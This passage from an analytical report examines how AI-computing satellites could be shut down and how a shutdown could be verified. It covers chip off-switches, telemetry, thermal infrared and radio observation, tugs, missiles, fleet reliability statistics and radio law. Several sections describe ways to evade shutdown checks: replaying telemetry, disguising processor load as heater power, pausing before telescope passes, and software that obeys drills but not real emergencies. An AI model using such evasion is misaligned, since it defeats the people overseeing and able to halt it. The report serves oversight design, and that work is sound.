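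Time is another obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If work began in early 2027, the first chips would be ready between mid-2028 and early 2031. SpaceX hopes to start launching Starmind satellites in late 2027, so the early ones would not have off-switches. However, they would work for about five years and be gone by the mid-2030s.

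### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring new security measures for exported AI chips, but not off-switches. The version of the Chip Security Act that Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025 required exporters to be able to verify where their chips were. It also required the Commerce Department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips (AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025*, 2025). Critics thought this could lead to kill switches (Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*).

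The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) dropped the study of modified functions. It added a clause saying that the Act doesn't direct the department to require anything that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch", though the clause doesn't forbid kill switches.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible security measures. Under a version from June, the department could require a report whenever a security measure failed to confirm that a chip was still in legitimate hands (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), but the chip would keep working.

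The semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its tracking software.

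On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal describes this as the last approval needed from congressional leaders. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but as of 5 December it had not.

Even then, it might not apply to most orbital data centres. The published drafts cover chips sent to or transferred within a foreign country, and launching a payload into space isn't an export under US rules. A company that bought its chips in the United States and launched them from Florida or Texas would probably not have to track them, let alone be able to turn them off.

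## Checking that a satellite is off, and what can be done if it is not

After sending a shutdown order, the operator has to check whether the processors stopped. The evidence comes from the satellite's telemetry and from instruments that observe the satellite from a distance. A foreign government or a rival company usually has only the remote observations.

### Readings from the satellite

When a payload drawing 100 kilowatts shuts down, several readings should change together. The current to the processors drops at once, the solar wings deliver less power, and the radiators, the panels that shed the processors' heat into space, begin to cool. One broken sensor can mislead an operator who checks a single reading, but it won't change all of them together. The operator can also compare the power supplied with the power accounted for. If the wings deliver 60 kilowatts, the platform uses 5 and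 the battery is full, something on board is using the other 55.

An intruder who controlled the flight computer could defeat this check by replaying telemetry recorded while the payload was off. The operator would then need a measurement from outside the satellite.

A satellite that sends no telemetry may still be on. The first data NASA recovered from IMAGE in 2018 suggested its main control system was working, according to SpaceWar's *Latest Data From IMAGE Indicates Spacecrafts Power Functional* (2018).

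### Leaked radio signals

A working satellite leaks faint radio noise from its fast digital circuits and power supplies, even with its transmitter off. Bassa, Di Vruno and colleagues (2024), in *Bright unintended electromagnetic radiation from second-generation Starlink satellites*, looked for this noise with LOFAR, a radio telescope in the Netherlands. They detected all 97 Starlink satellites that crossed the telescope's view during one hour of observing between 110 and 188 MHz. The newer satellites leaked up to 32 times as strongly as the older ones. The *Quiet Skies Report* (2025) lists onboard computers and payload electronics among the sources, so racks of AI processors would probably leak noise too.

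The noise is hard to interpret. *A reversed solar illumination dependence of unintended emission from Starlink Direct-to-Cell satellites* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 Starlink satellites that carry an extra payload for mobile phones with 1,623 that don't. The phone satellites' noise was about twice as strong in the Earth's shadow as in sunlight, while the others' noise was slightly stronger in sunlight. The researchers suspect equipment that runs more when the satellite is cold, but could not identify it.

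Radio leakage shows that some of a satellite's electronics are running, but they might belong to the flight computer rather than the AI processors. A telescope might detect no leakage from a well-shielded satellite, and leakage is also harder to detect from farther away. *Limits on Unintended Radio Emission from Geostationary and Geosynchronous Satellites* (2025) reports no significant sign of leakage from satellites in those high orbits. An observer could judge better by comparing new observations with earlier recordings of the same satellite, made with its processors on and then off.

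### The heat of a working computer

Nearly all the electricity that a processor uses turns into heat. In a vacuum, a satellite can lose that heat only by radiating it, mostly as infrared. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power P that a surface radiates:

P = εσAT⁴

where ε is the emissivity (1 for a perfect radiator), σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴, A is the area and T is the temperature in kelvins. At an emissivity of 0.9 and a temperature of 330 K (57 °C), each square metre sheds 605 watts. Shedding 100 kilowatts therefore takes 165 square metres, or both faces of a panel about nine metres square. If the processors stop and only 5 kilowatts of other equipment stays on, the radiator cools towards

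330 × (5 / 100)^¼ = 156 K

which is −117 °C.

A real radiator would stay warmer because the Earth also gives off heat. At an altitude of 600 km, a panel that is edge-on to both the Earth and the Sun absorbs about 53 watts per square metre on each face. The table includes this effect.

| Heat load | Temperature ignoring the Earth's heat | Temperature including it | Brightness at a wavelength of 10 micrometres |
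|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW | 330 K | 337 K | 100% |
| 50 kW | 278 K | 289 K | 49% |
| 20 kW | 221 K | 242 K | 18% |
| 10 kW | 186 K | 217 K | 9% |
| 5 kW | 156 K | 201 K | 5% |
| None | close to 0 K | 180 K | 2% |

The change is also fairly quick. If half a tonne of metal and coolant had to cool along with the radiator, the radiator would fall below 250 K about 15 minutes after shutdown.

The satellite as a whole, however, gives off the same amount of heat whether its processors are on or off. The 700 square metres of solar wings on a Starmind satellite would absorb roughly 850 kilowatts of sunlight, all of which the satellite has to give off again. While the processors run, 100 kilowatts of this leaves the wings as electricity and is given off as heat by the radiators. When they stop, nearly all of that 100 kilowatts stays in the wings and warms them by about 9 K. Catsamas, Caddy and colleagues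 (2025), in *Thermal infrared characterization of spatially unresolved resident space objects*, likewise expect solar panels to be warmer when a satellite is idle. An observer therefore has to measure the radiators and the wings separately.

### What telescopes can make out

In 2006, NASA could not tell from the heat of its silent IMAGE satellite whether it was in safe mode or completely dead. NASA's *IMAGE Failure Review Board Final Presentation* (2006) compares predictions with measurements by the Air Force observatory in Hawaii that also checked the satellite's spin. Over the course of an observation, a satellite in safe mode should have warmed from 258 to 303 K and a dead one from 260 to 306 K, with an uncertainty of 5 K. The observatory measured 250 to 310 K, which fitted both predictions about equally well. IMAGE's solar cells covered about nine times the area of its radiators, so they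 dominated the measurement. NASA also sent commands to turn on heaters in the payload, but by mid-April the bad weather that delayed the spin test had prevented all nine attempts to look for the warming.

A data-centre satellite would be much easier to observe than IMAGE, which was only 2.25 metres across and spent most of its time tens of thousands of kilometres away. The finest detail a telescope can make out is about 1.22 times the wavelength times the distance, divided by the width of its mirror. For the observatory's 3.6-metre telescope, observing at 10 micrometres, this is about two metres at a distance of 600 km. A radiator nine metres across and wings spanning 70 metres would therefore appear as separate objects, at least in good conditions. Both might be edge-on from directly below, so the telescope would need to view the satellite at an angle.

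Astronomers have used the same telescope to measure heat from satellites in low orbit. *Time-resolved infrared spectrophotometric observations of Fengyun 1C and associated resident space objects* (Skinner, Russell and colleagues, 2009) reports the infrared spectrum of a Chinese weather satellite, recorded before China destroyed it.

A telescope in space avoids the weather and the infrared glow of the atmosphere. In *Remotely Monitoring the Activity of Satellites from Thermal Infrared Imaging*, Caddy, Catsamas and colleagues describe a communications satellite they found by chance in old images from NASA's WISE space telescope. The temperature they calculated matched the operator's telemetry and was high enough to show that a heater was on. They estimate that, even if a satellite appears as a single point, a telescope like WISE could tell two of its components apart in as little as ten seconds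 if their temperatures differ by about 100 °C, or in about five minutes if they differ by 10 °C.

On the figures above, the radiators and wings of a working data-centre satellite would be within 5 K of each other, but after a shutdown they would differ by about 140 K. That difference should be detectable, though perhaps not in ten seconds, because the cold radiators would be faint beside the much larger, warmer wings.

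An ordinary photograph can show whether a satellite's solar wings are still attached and facing the Sun. If they aren't, the processors will soon run out of power, but otherwise the photograph can't show whether the processors are running. About a day after Starlink-35956 failed in December 2025, the American company Vantor photographed it from 241 km away. The image, which had a resolution of 12 cm according to *Doomed SpaceX Starlink satellite photographed from orbit*, showed that the satellite was mostly intact. Owners can't prevent such pictures, and Vantor (2025) has published one of a Chinese reconnaissance satellite, Shijian-26, with a resolution of 1.9 cm.

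### How to hide a running computer

A satellite's heat shows how much power it uses but not what the power is for. Demars, Packard and colleagues warn in *High-Fidelity Simulation of Dynamic Thermal Satellite Signatures with MuSES* that several explanations can usually fit the same observations. For example, an operator might claim that 20 kilowatts was running heaters to keep the coolant from freezing when it was actually running a fifth of the processors. The claim would be plausible because ammonia, a common spacecraft coolant, freezes at 195 K, and a radiator with no load would cool to about 180 K.

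A partial shutdown is also hard to recognise. If an operator left 5 kilowatts of processors running on top of the 5 kilowatts for other equipment, the radiator would be 16 K warmer than after a full shutdown. A telescope might measure that difference, but an observer who didn't know exactly how much power the other equipment needed couldn't tell what caused it. Somebody who knew when telescopes would be watching could also pause the processors half an hour before each pass. Observers could make this harder by using several telescopes, including some in orbit, and keeping their schedules secret.

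For data centres on the ground, Scher and Thiergart suggest giving an inspector temporary access while the owner runs known jobs. The inspector records power draw, network traffic and similar measurements, and later checks for departures from that pattern. The owner of a new satellite could likewise run it at a series of agreed power levels while telescopes recorded its heat. This would give inspectors a baseline for that satellite, though they would still have to rely on the owner's word about how any heaters were being used.

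### How inspectors check on the ground

Shutdown is much easier to verify on the ground. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors can measure the power entering a building, look for backup generators and, if necessary, take thermal images. If only some of the chips have to be off, inspectors can visit or install cameras. The owner could also take the chips out of their racks and stack them on a table.

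Thermal images from orbit already help monitor industrial sites. The British company SatVu sells them at a resolution of 3.5 metres, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure* reports that one set of images showed an Indian oil refinery running at reduced capacity. Partial shutdowns can therefore be visible to observers who know what normal operation looks like.

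A draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require owners to power off AI hardware if inspectors couldn't otherwise be sure nobody was misusing it. Inspectors on site, or another approved method, would then keep confirming it was off. The proposal cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses more than 1,400 cameras to help monitor nuclear sites.

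Inspectors can't visit a satellite in orbit, so they would have to rely on the treaty's other approved methods. One possibility is to install a sealed current meter on the payload's power line before launch, with its own transmitter and signing key. Neither the operator nor an intruder could then change its readings without detection. Inspectors would also need to examine the satellite before launch to make sure no other cable could power the processors.

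### Refusing service

If the processors keep running, other companies can refuse to carry the satellite's data. A Starmind satellite would lose contact if neighbouring satellites and the Starlink network rejected its laser links and no ground station responded to its backup radio. This would work against an intruder who had taken over some of the satellites, but not against SpaceX, which owns the network, unless a government ordered the ground stations to close.

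Network operators already refuse service on a large scale. In October 2025, SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. Refusing a satellite's connections could take minutes or hours and cost almost nothing per satellite. It also works for thousands of satellites at once, because they share the same network. Contracts can delay a refusal. When the Swedish Space Corporation decided in 2020 to stop serving Chinese customers from a station in Australia, it let the existing contract run until it expired.

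An isolated satellite can't receive new work, deliver results or send out a stolen model, but it can keep running jobs already on board unless a dead-man timer or expiring chip licences stop its processors.

Blocking only customers' data would still let the operator steer the satellite away from other objects, unless the intruder also controls the command link.

### Docking and towing

Another spacecraft can also retrieve the satellite. Northrop Grumman, an American aerospace company, has twice done the first part, reaching a satellite and attaching to it, with its mission extension vehicles. These push a probe into the satellite's engine nozzle and then take over its steering. The first docked with Intelsat 901 in February 2020, four and a half months after launch, and the second with Intelsat 10-02 in April 2021. Intelsat reportedly paid about $13 million a year for each. Both satellites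 were in or near geostationary orbit and held steady, and their owner wanted the help.

In January 2022, China's Shijian-21 towed a dead navigation satellite from geostationary orbit to about 3,000 km above that orbit. The tow is the closest precedent for removing a satellite that operators can't control, but it took place in an orbit where satellites are few and drift slowly past one another.

Northrop Grumman's next model, the Mission Robotic Vehicle, launched on 21 July 2026 with robotic equipment that NASA helped to develop (NASA, 2026). It has two arms with seven joints each and needs about a year to reach its working orbit (Brown, 2026, *The Mission Robotic Vehicle launched on July 21 with two seven-jointed arms*). It will then spend a decade attaching small propulsion units to ageing satellites (Spaceflight Now, 2026, *SpaceX to launch novel geosynchronous robotic servicing satellite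 on decade-long mission*).

Companies have made less progress in low Earth orbit, where data-centre satellites will fly. The Japanese company Astroscale launched ADRAS-J in February 2024 to inspect an abandoned rocket stage weighing about three tonnes. The spacecraft came within 15 metres of the stage by the end of that year, but it was not built to grab it. Astroscale plans to launch a successor, ADRAS-J2, in Japan's 2027 fiscal year to catch the stage and lower its orbit. The contract for this one object is worth about 12 billion yen (about $80 million), whereas launching a two-tonne satellite costs about $3 million at today's prices.

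A tug could stop the satellite's processors without bringing it down from orbit. If it turned the solar wings away from the Sun, the battery would probably run out within an hour or so. But working pointing controls would resist the turn, and a tumbling satellite could hit the tug with its 70-metre wings. A satellite with only small electric engines also has no large nozzle for a tug's probe to enter. Its builder could make capture easier by adding a plate for a tug to grip, which would be cheap but would have to be done before launch.

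In the sample layout that SpaceX gave the FCC, each sun-synchronous group would have more than 11,000 satellites in a single orbital plane, about 4 km apart on average, so a tug could move between them with little fuel. But the orbits tilted 30 degrees would have only 333 satellites per plane, and a tug going directly to the next plane would need a change in velocity of about 800 metres per second.

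Even so, tugs are too slow for an emergency involving a whole fleet. If each removal took a month, removing 1,000 satellites in a year would require about 83 tugs. At $10 million per removal, far less than Astroscale's contract, the total cost would be $10 billion. That many tugs would also alarm other countries. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *US launches robotic satellite mechanic with dual-use technology* that the arms that repair a satellite could be used to attack one.

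### Destroying the satellite

Military forces can interfere with a satellite without breaking it up, but this doesn't reliably stop its computer. Jamming blocks commands and data but leaves the processors running, and a laser that blinds a camera doesn't affect them. A powerful microwave weapon might burn out the electronics, though no country is publicly known to have used one against a satellite.

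A missile would stop the processors. Since 2007, four countries have each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile launched from the ground or a ship.

| Date | Country | Satellite | Altitude | Tracked pieces | What happened to the debris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | China | Fengyun-1C | about 860 km | more than 3,000 | Most is still in orbit |
| February 2008 | United States | USA-193 | about 250 km | 174 | All came down within two years |
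| March 2019 | India | Microsat-R | about 280 km | about 130 | All came down within about three years |
| November 2021 | Russia | Cosmos 1408 | about 480 km | about 1,800 | Most came down within about three years |

The American operation took weeks of preparation and cost around $100 million. Its target was a failed spy satellite that was about to re-enter, so the debris fell quickly. Most of Starmind's satellites would fly in the region where pieces of Fengyun-1C have been circling for nearly 20 years. If each destroyed satellite produced 3,000 large pieces, shooting down 1,000 satellites would add three million pieces to the roughly 40,000 objects that surveillance networks track today. Some of the new pieces would hit other satellites in the fleet, only a few kilometres away, and leave them out of control.

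Nuclear weapons are the only weapons known to have disabled several satellites at once. The Starfish Prime test of 1962 damaged Telstar 1 and other satellites over several months, regardless of who owned them. Another such explosion would damage far more satellites belonging to others, and it might not quickly stop a well-shielded computer.

An attack could also start or widen a war. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that a country might take an attack on one orbital data centre as part of a campaign against all its space infrastructure. The institute wants governments, cloud companies and satellite operators to set up crisis channels, so that nobody mistakes a malfunction or a cloud of debris for a deliberate attack. A government would need the same channels before shooting down its own runaway satellite, since other countries would at first see only a missile launch and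 an explosion.

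## From one satellite to a whole fleet: the reliability arithmetic

If an operator ordered a million satellites to stop computing, some would continue. To estimate how many, we first need the probability that a single order to one satellite works.

### One order to one satellite

A shutdown order has to get through several steps in a row, and it fails if any step fails. Engineers call this a series system. Its reliability is the product of its steps' reliabilities, as in this example with invented figures.

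| Step | Chance that it works |
|---|---|
| The order reaches the satellite | 98% |
| The satellite accepts it as genuine | 99.5% |
| The decoder passes it on | 99.8% |
| The power switch opens | 99% |
| All four | 96.3% |

When failures are rare, adding their probabilities gives almost the same answer, 2 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 1 = 3.7%. A perfect decoder would lower that only to 3.5%, while halving the link's failures would lower it to 2.7%, so the link is the better place to spend money.

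With backups, the engineer multiplies the chances of failure instead. If the satellite has two complete chains and either can cut the power, the order fails only if both chains fail, which here has a chance of about 1 in 750. The chains can also be connected at every step, so that either receiver can feed either decoder, and so on. The order then fails only if both copies of the same step fail, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 1,900. But a short circuit can spread through the connections from one chain to the other.

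The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Guide to Reusable Launch and Reentry Vehicle Reliability Analysis* (2005), written for companies seeking launch licences, gives the formulas for both arrangements. In its example, an engine's propellant flows through two single valves, which work 95% and 97% of the time, and then through two pairs of valves, where each pair needs only one working valve. The whole system works 91.6% of the time, and the two single valves cause more than 90% of the failures. Similarly, a satellite with two receivers and two decoders but only one payload switch is no more reliable than that switch.

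A spare that stays off until the main unit fails needs something to detect the failure and turn the spare on. Suppose a receiver has about a 5% chance of failing during the mission. If two receivers are always on, the chance that both fail is about 0.24%. A spare that is off doesn't wear out, so with perfect switching that chance would fall to 0.12%. If the switching works only 90% of the time, the chance rises to 0.6%, which is worse than leaving both on. On NASA's IMAGE satellite, the automatic reset never detected that the breaker had tripped.

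### Failures that backups share

These sums assume that one failure doesn't make another more likely. In a common-cause failure, a single fault disables a main system and its backup together. *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026) describes the beta-factor model as the most widely adopted way to account for such failures in the nuclear, railway and process industries. Beta (β) is the fraction of a unit's failures that come from shared causes. According to *Beta Factor Model*, a help page from the engineering software company PTC, the model assumes that a shared cause disables every unit in the group at once.

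If each of n command routes fails with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is roughly

((1 − β)p)ⁿ + βp

The first term covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and it shrinks quickly as the engineer adds routes. The second term doesn't depend on n. The results below use invented values of 1% for p and 5% for β.

| Command routes | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 5% |
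|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2,000 |

Adding a second route helps a great deal, a third barely helps, and a fourth doesn't help at all. For an engineer who has two routes, halving β by giving the two routes different software or separate power supplies is better than adding any number of similar routes. It reduces the chance of losing both to about 1 in 2,900.

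Estimating β is difficult. Under the international safety standard IEC 61508, engineers answer a checklist about design and working practices and convert the score into a value for β. Govardhan Rao finds that this often gives a rather high value. The standard also focuses mostly on design, whereas the main contributors to common-cause failures in historical railway data were operational. For a satellite fleet, operational causes would include a bad software update or a mistake in the control centre.

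Some of the best measurements of how often paired components fail together come from nuclear power. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses records from American plants between 2006 and 2020. For one class of motor-driven pump, installed in pairs, about 1% of failures disabled both pumps. The figure was about 3.5% when the cause was environmental. Environmental causes include heat, vibration and radiation, all of which two receivers on one satellite share.

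Even this industry is running short of data, because common-cause failures at the plants fell from about 33 a year around 2000 to about three a year in 2017–2020. AI satellites have hardly any operating record. Software also makes common-cause failures more likely, since two copies of the same program will usually respond to the same faulty input in the same way, so β is close to 100% for that kind of fault.

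### The Starlink outage of July 2025

The two-and-a-half-hour Starlink outage of 24 July 2025 was a shared failure of this kind. The network then had roughly 8,000 satellites (Bloomberg's *SpaceX's Starlink Says Network Restored After Outage*, 2025). Michael Nicolls, a Starlink vice president, blamed the "failure of key internal software services that operate the core network" (Pakistan Today's *Elon Musk's Starlink network suffers rare global outage*, 2025). The satellites and other hardware did not cause the outage (Engadget's *Starlink outage*, 2025).

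Outside measurements fit a software failure. *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, describes customers' terminals reconnecting gradually and in no clear regional pattern. Broken hardware might have produced a regional pattern. Thousands of satellites could stand in for one another, but this did not help when the software coordinating them failed.

The outage interrupted customers' service, but SpaceX may still have been able to command its satellites throughout. Even so, Starmind's shutdown orders would normally travel over Starlink's laser network, so a similar failure could block them. One such outage a year would make the route unavailable about 0.03% of the time. If orders came at random moments, that alone would limit the route's reliability to 99.97%, however many spare lasers each satellite carried. But emergencies don't come at random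 moments, and an intruder or faulty update that makes a shutdown necessary may also bring down the network.

### A million satellites

No standard sets a figure for how reliably an operator must be able to stop an AI payload, so the table uses the closest equivalents. The last column assumes 120 kilowatts per satellite.

| Chance that each satellite obeys | Comparable standard | Still running, out of a million | Computing power left |
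|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | ESA's basic minimum for passivation | 100,000 | 12 gigawatts |
| 99% | US goal for disposal in large constellations | 10,000 | 1.2 gigawatts |
| 99.9% | US requirement for destroying stray rockets | 1,000 | 120 megawatts |
| 99.9999% | None | 1 on average | 120 kilowatts |

If each satellite independently carries out an order with probability R, the chance that all N satellites do so is Rᴺ. For a fleet of one million satellites with R = 99.9999%, that chance is about 37%. Raising it to 99% would require each satellite to fail no more than about once in 100 million orders.

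These averages also don't distinguish separate failures from shared ones. Suppose two operators each have a million satellites. In the first fleet, each satellite independently ignores one shutdown order in 1,000. In the second, a shared fault makes the whole fleet ignore one order in 1,000. Both fleets are 99.9% reliable and leave an average of 1,000 satellites running per order. But the first operator has about 1,000 still running every time, while the second usually has none and occasionally has all million.

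Repeating the shutdown order helps only with temporary failures. Suppose 1% of a million satellites stay on after the first order, 9,000 because of a passing problem such as interference and 1,000 because of a broken part. If the passing problems recur at the same rate, about 1,080 satellites will still be running after a second order and about 1,000 after a third. The operator then needs a different way to switch off the rest.

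### When the last few matter

Stopping most of the fleet is enough when the harm depends on the total amount of computing. An operator that needs to free up radio spectrum, or halt a huge job that requires many satellites working together, can tolerate 1,000 scattered satellites still running out of a million. If shutdowns fail independently, the chance that ten particular neighbours all keep running is 1 in 10³⁰, so a job that needs ten adjacent satellites will almost certainly stop. But if the satellites still running all come from one faulty production batch and fly together, they could keep working as a group.

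The last few satellites that fail to switch off matter if one is enough to do harm. A single satellite could store and run a stolen AI model, and could send a copy to any neighbour that somebody turned back on. In that case, 99.9% reliability is poor, and the operator would also have to keep the rest of the fleet off and cut the laser links of the satellites still running.

The same arithmetic applies to false shutdowns. In a fleet of a million, even the 99.99% standard for RUAG's passivation unit would allow up to 100 satellites to destroy their own power supplies by accident.

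### What tests can prove

An operator can test a shutdown system by using it, but a run of successes only limits how high the probability of failure could be. If a system fails with probability f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out a value of f if it would make the observed result less than 5% likely. After n trials without a failure, the highest value they can't rule out, called the 95% upper confidence bound, is about 3/n.

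| Reliability to demonstrate at 95% confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.9999% | about 3 million |

Showing with 95% confidence that a system is at least 99.9% reliable takes 2,995 trials if none fail, and about 4,740 if one does. A system has to be much more reliable than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that was exactly 99.9% reliable would get through 2,995 trials without a failure only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance, a system would have to fail no more than about once in 28,000 attempts.

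A large fleet makes this many tests practical. The operator could turn off the processors on 3,000 satellites for a minute each and lose only 50 satellite-hours of computing, plus the time they take to restart. However, if one control centre sends all 3,000 orders in one afternoon, the control centre itself has been tested only once. To bound the chance of a shared failure, n has to be the number of separate occasions. Monthly drills over five years give an n of 60, and even if every drill succeeds, the upper bound on the chance of a fleet-wide failure is still about 5%.

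Strictly speaking, the count also starts again whenever the operator changes the relevant software or hardware. Irreversible steps, such as blowing a fuse so that the payload can never restart, are harder to test because each trial uses up a satellite. Satellites at the end of their lives are the obvious ones to use for these trials.

### Rockets that must destroy themselves

For decades, rockets have carried flight termination systems, which destroy a rocket that goes off course or stop its engines before it can reach a populated area. Where US rules call for a highly reliable flight termination system, *14 CFR Part 450* (2021) requires a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. The equipment on the rocket and any equipment on the ground must each meet this standard, so a system that uses both and only just meets it would work 99.8% of the time. Part 450 has governed all US launch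 licensing since March 2026 (FAA (2026)).

No company can destroy 2,995 rockets to prove the figure, so the rule accepts a combination of design, analysis and testing. An older version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 CFR § 417.309* (2011), explained the analysis in more detail. It required engineers to predict the system's reliability from that of its components, allowing for wear from storage, transport and handling, and to consider how the system interacted with the rocket.

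That interaction went wrong on 20 April 2023, during the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship. The rocket left its planned path, and its onboard safety system automatically issued a destruct command. SpaceX said the detonators all fired as expected, but Jonathan O'Callaghan reports in *Aerospace America* that the rocket tumbled in one piece for another 40 seconds. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said the explosives had taken "way too long to rupture the tanks" and that the rocket needed a much longer detonating cord. The pieces fell into the Gulf of Mexico and hurt nobody. The FAA (2023) listed 63 corrective actions for SpaceX, including more analysis and testing of the safety system.

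A component count would have rated the shutdown a success because the computer, the command and the detonators all worked, but the intended physical effect was missing. An AI satellite could fail in the same way if its switch opened correctly but the processors kept running on power from another cable. A reliability calculation covers only the failures that somebody thought to include, so at least some tests have to check that the processors actually stop.

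Termination also depends on someone deciding to use the system. In February 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B rocket veered off course just after launch and crashed near a village. The rocket had a termination system, but a retired US Air Force officer told O'Callaghan that China chose not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. China reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest there were hundreds.

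People can also stop a rocket by mistake. In May 2017, a safety officer in New Zealand ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after losing contact with it, and the company traced the lost contact to a programming error in ground equipment. Automatic systems decide in milliseconds, while a person takes three to five seconds, but automatic systems can be wrong too. In a fleet of satellites, one decision covers every machine, so hesitation in the control room is a common-cause failure that affects them all at once.

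### What Starlink's record can prove

The 3/n rule applies only to a record without failures. With one, two, three or four failures, the 3 becomes 4.7, 6.3, 7.8 or 9.2 respectively. SpaceX had lost contact with three of the 415 Starlink satellites whose disposal began in the six months to May 2026, which gives an upper bound of 1.9% on the failure rate. Adding Starlink-35956, which has since burned up, raises the bound to 2.2%. These disposals alone therefore don't demonstrate 99% reliability. Even a perfect record would have left a bound of 0.7%, which is much too high to demonstrate 99.9% reliability.

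The record of the whole fleet is stronger. Its four disposal failures put an upper bound of 0.9% on the chance that a satellite fails during a five-year life, which just meets the 99% goal. If we use the wider count of seven failures, the estimate is 0.7% and the upper bound is 1.2%, so SpaceX is probably meeting the goal, but the data don't prove it. Both bounds assume that failures are independent, so the true uncertainty is greater if the three that came within 12 days had a common cause.

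Working Starlink satellites manoeuvre very reliably. SpaceX reports 207,152 collision-avoidance manoeuvres in the same six months, and only 22 cases in which a satellite failed to reduce the risk as intended. It attributes 19 of those to poor or late data about the other object. The other three happened while Space-Track.org, the website that distributes the US military's collision warnings, was temporarily down. SpaceX did not blame a satellite for any of the 22. If no satellite was at fault, the upper bound on the satellites' own failure rate is about 1 in 69,000 manoeuvres, although this excludes satellites that can no longer manoeuvre at all.

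Planned retirements similarly leave out broken satellites, because most disposal orders go to machines that are working well. SpaceX can also choose the date and resend an order that doesn't get through. Disposal tests the engines and steering rather than the payload's power switch.

Suppose an intruder has taken over 1,000 satellites in a fleet of a million. The healthy ones shut down when ordered 99.99% of the time, and the compromised ones half the time. Years of retiring healthy satellites would suggest a reliability of 99.99%. But if the operator sent an emergency shutdown order to the whole fleet, about 100 healthy satellites and 500 compromised ones would keep running, so most of those still running would be the ones the operator needed to stop. A random drill on 3,000 satellites would include only about three compromised ones, too few to reveal their higher failure rate.

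Even the 50% is optimistic, because it assumes that failures are random, and an intruder would cause them deliberately. If testers tried a million combinations of conditions and found one that blocked the shutdown order, they might put the risk at one in a million, but an intruder who knew of that combination would use it every time. Software that detected a drill could also shut down when ordered during the drill but keep running in an emergency. Running more of the ordinary trials would not rule out either problem.

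Operators could get better evidence by causing faults on purpose. Before a retiring satellite starts its descent, engineers could crash its flight computer, turn off its lasers or give a team of testers control of its payload, and then try to cut the processors' power. For each kind of fault, they would need 29 trials to show 90% reliability and 299 to show 99%. Testing twenty kinds of fault 299 times each would take 5,980 satellites, about 3% of the 200,000 or so that a million-satellite fleet would retire in a year. Some tests would leave a satellite stranded, so operators should run them at low altitudes, where air drag would soon bring it down.

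## Legal duties and the power to order a shutdown

An operator that can shut down its satellites may not want to. A government that wants them shut down then needs the legal power to order a shutdown, and its courts need jurisdiction over someone who can send the command.

### The duty to stop transmitting

International law already requires satellites to have an off-switch, but only for their radios. The requirement is in the Radio Regulations, a treaty on sharing radio frequencies between countries that is administered by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Article 22 of the treaty, *Space services*, requires satellites to carry devices that ensure "immediate cessation of their radio emissions by telecommand" whenever the regulations call for it.

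In 2003, the ITU reminded satellite users of the rule in Article 22 because some satellites transmitting near 2.2 and 8.2 GHz might lack the required device. The International Amateur Radio Union (IARU, 2019) advises amateur satellite builders to make the off-command work independently of every other system on board. Article 22 doesn't require this or specify how reliable the device must be. Galaxy 15's operator could normally turn off its payload by command, but not during the eight months when the satellite didn't respond.

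American commercial operators have a looser duty. In July 2026, the FCC adopted a new rulebook for satellites, *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026). Section 100.202(b) requires satellites to have "appropriate devices" that are sure to stop their transmissions, and gives battery life, timers and ground commands as examples. The older rule, *Cessation of emissions* in the Code of Federal Regulations, has nearly the same wording. Explorer 7's one-year timer would have met this standard if it had worked.

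The eCFR's *Space station*, by contrast, requires amateur satellites to be able to stop transmitting by command whenever the FCC orders it. The written rule is therefore stricter for amateur satellites than for orbital data centres. The difference may matter little in practice, because the United States has also agreed to the ITU's rule.

None of these rules covers computing, so an operator could obey an order to stop transmitting and leave the processors running. The rules also don't cover laser links, including Starmind's main ones, because the Radio Regulations stop at 3,000 GHz and communication lasers work at nearly 200,000 GHz.

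### Which government can give the order

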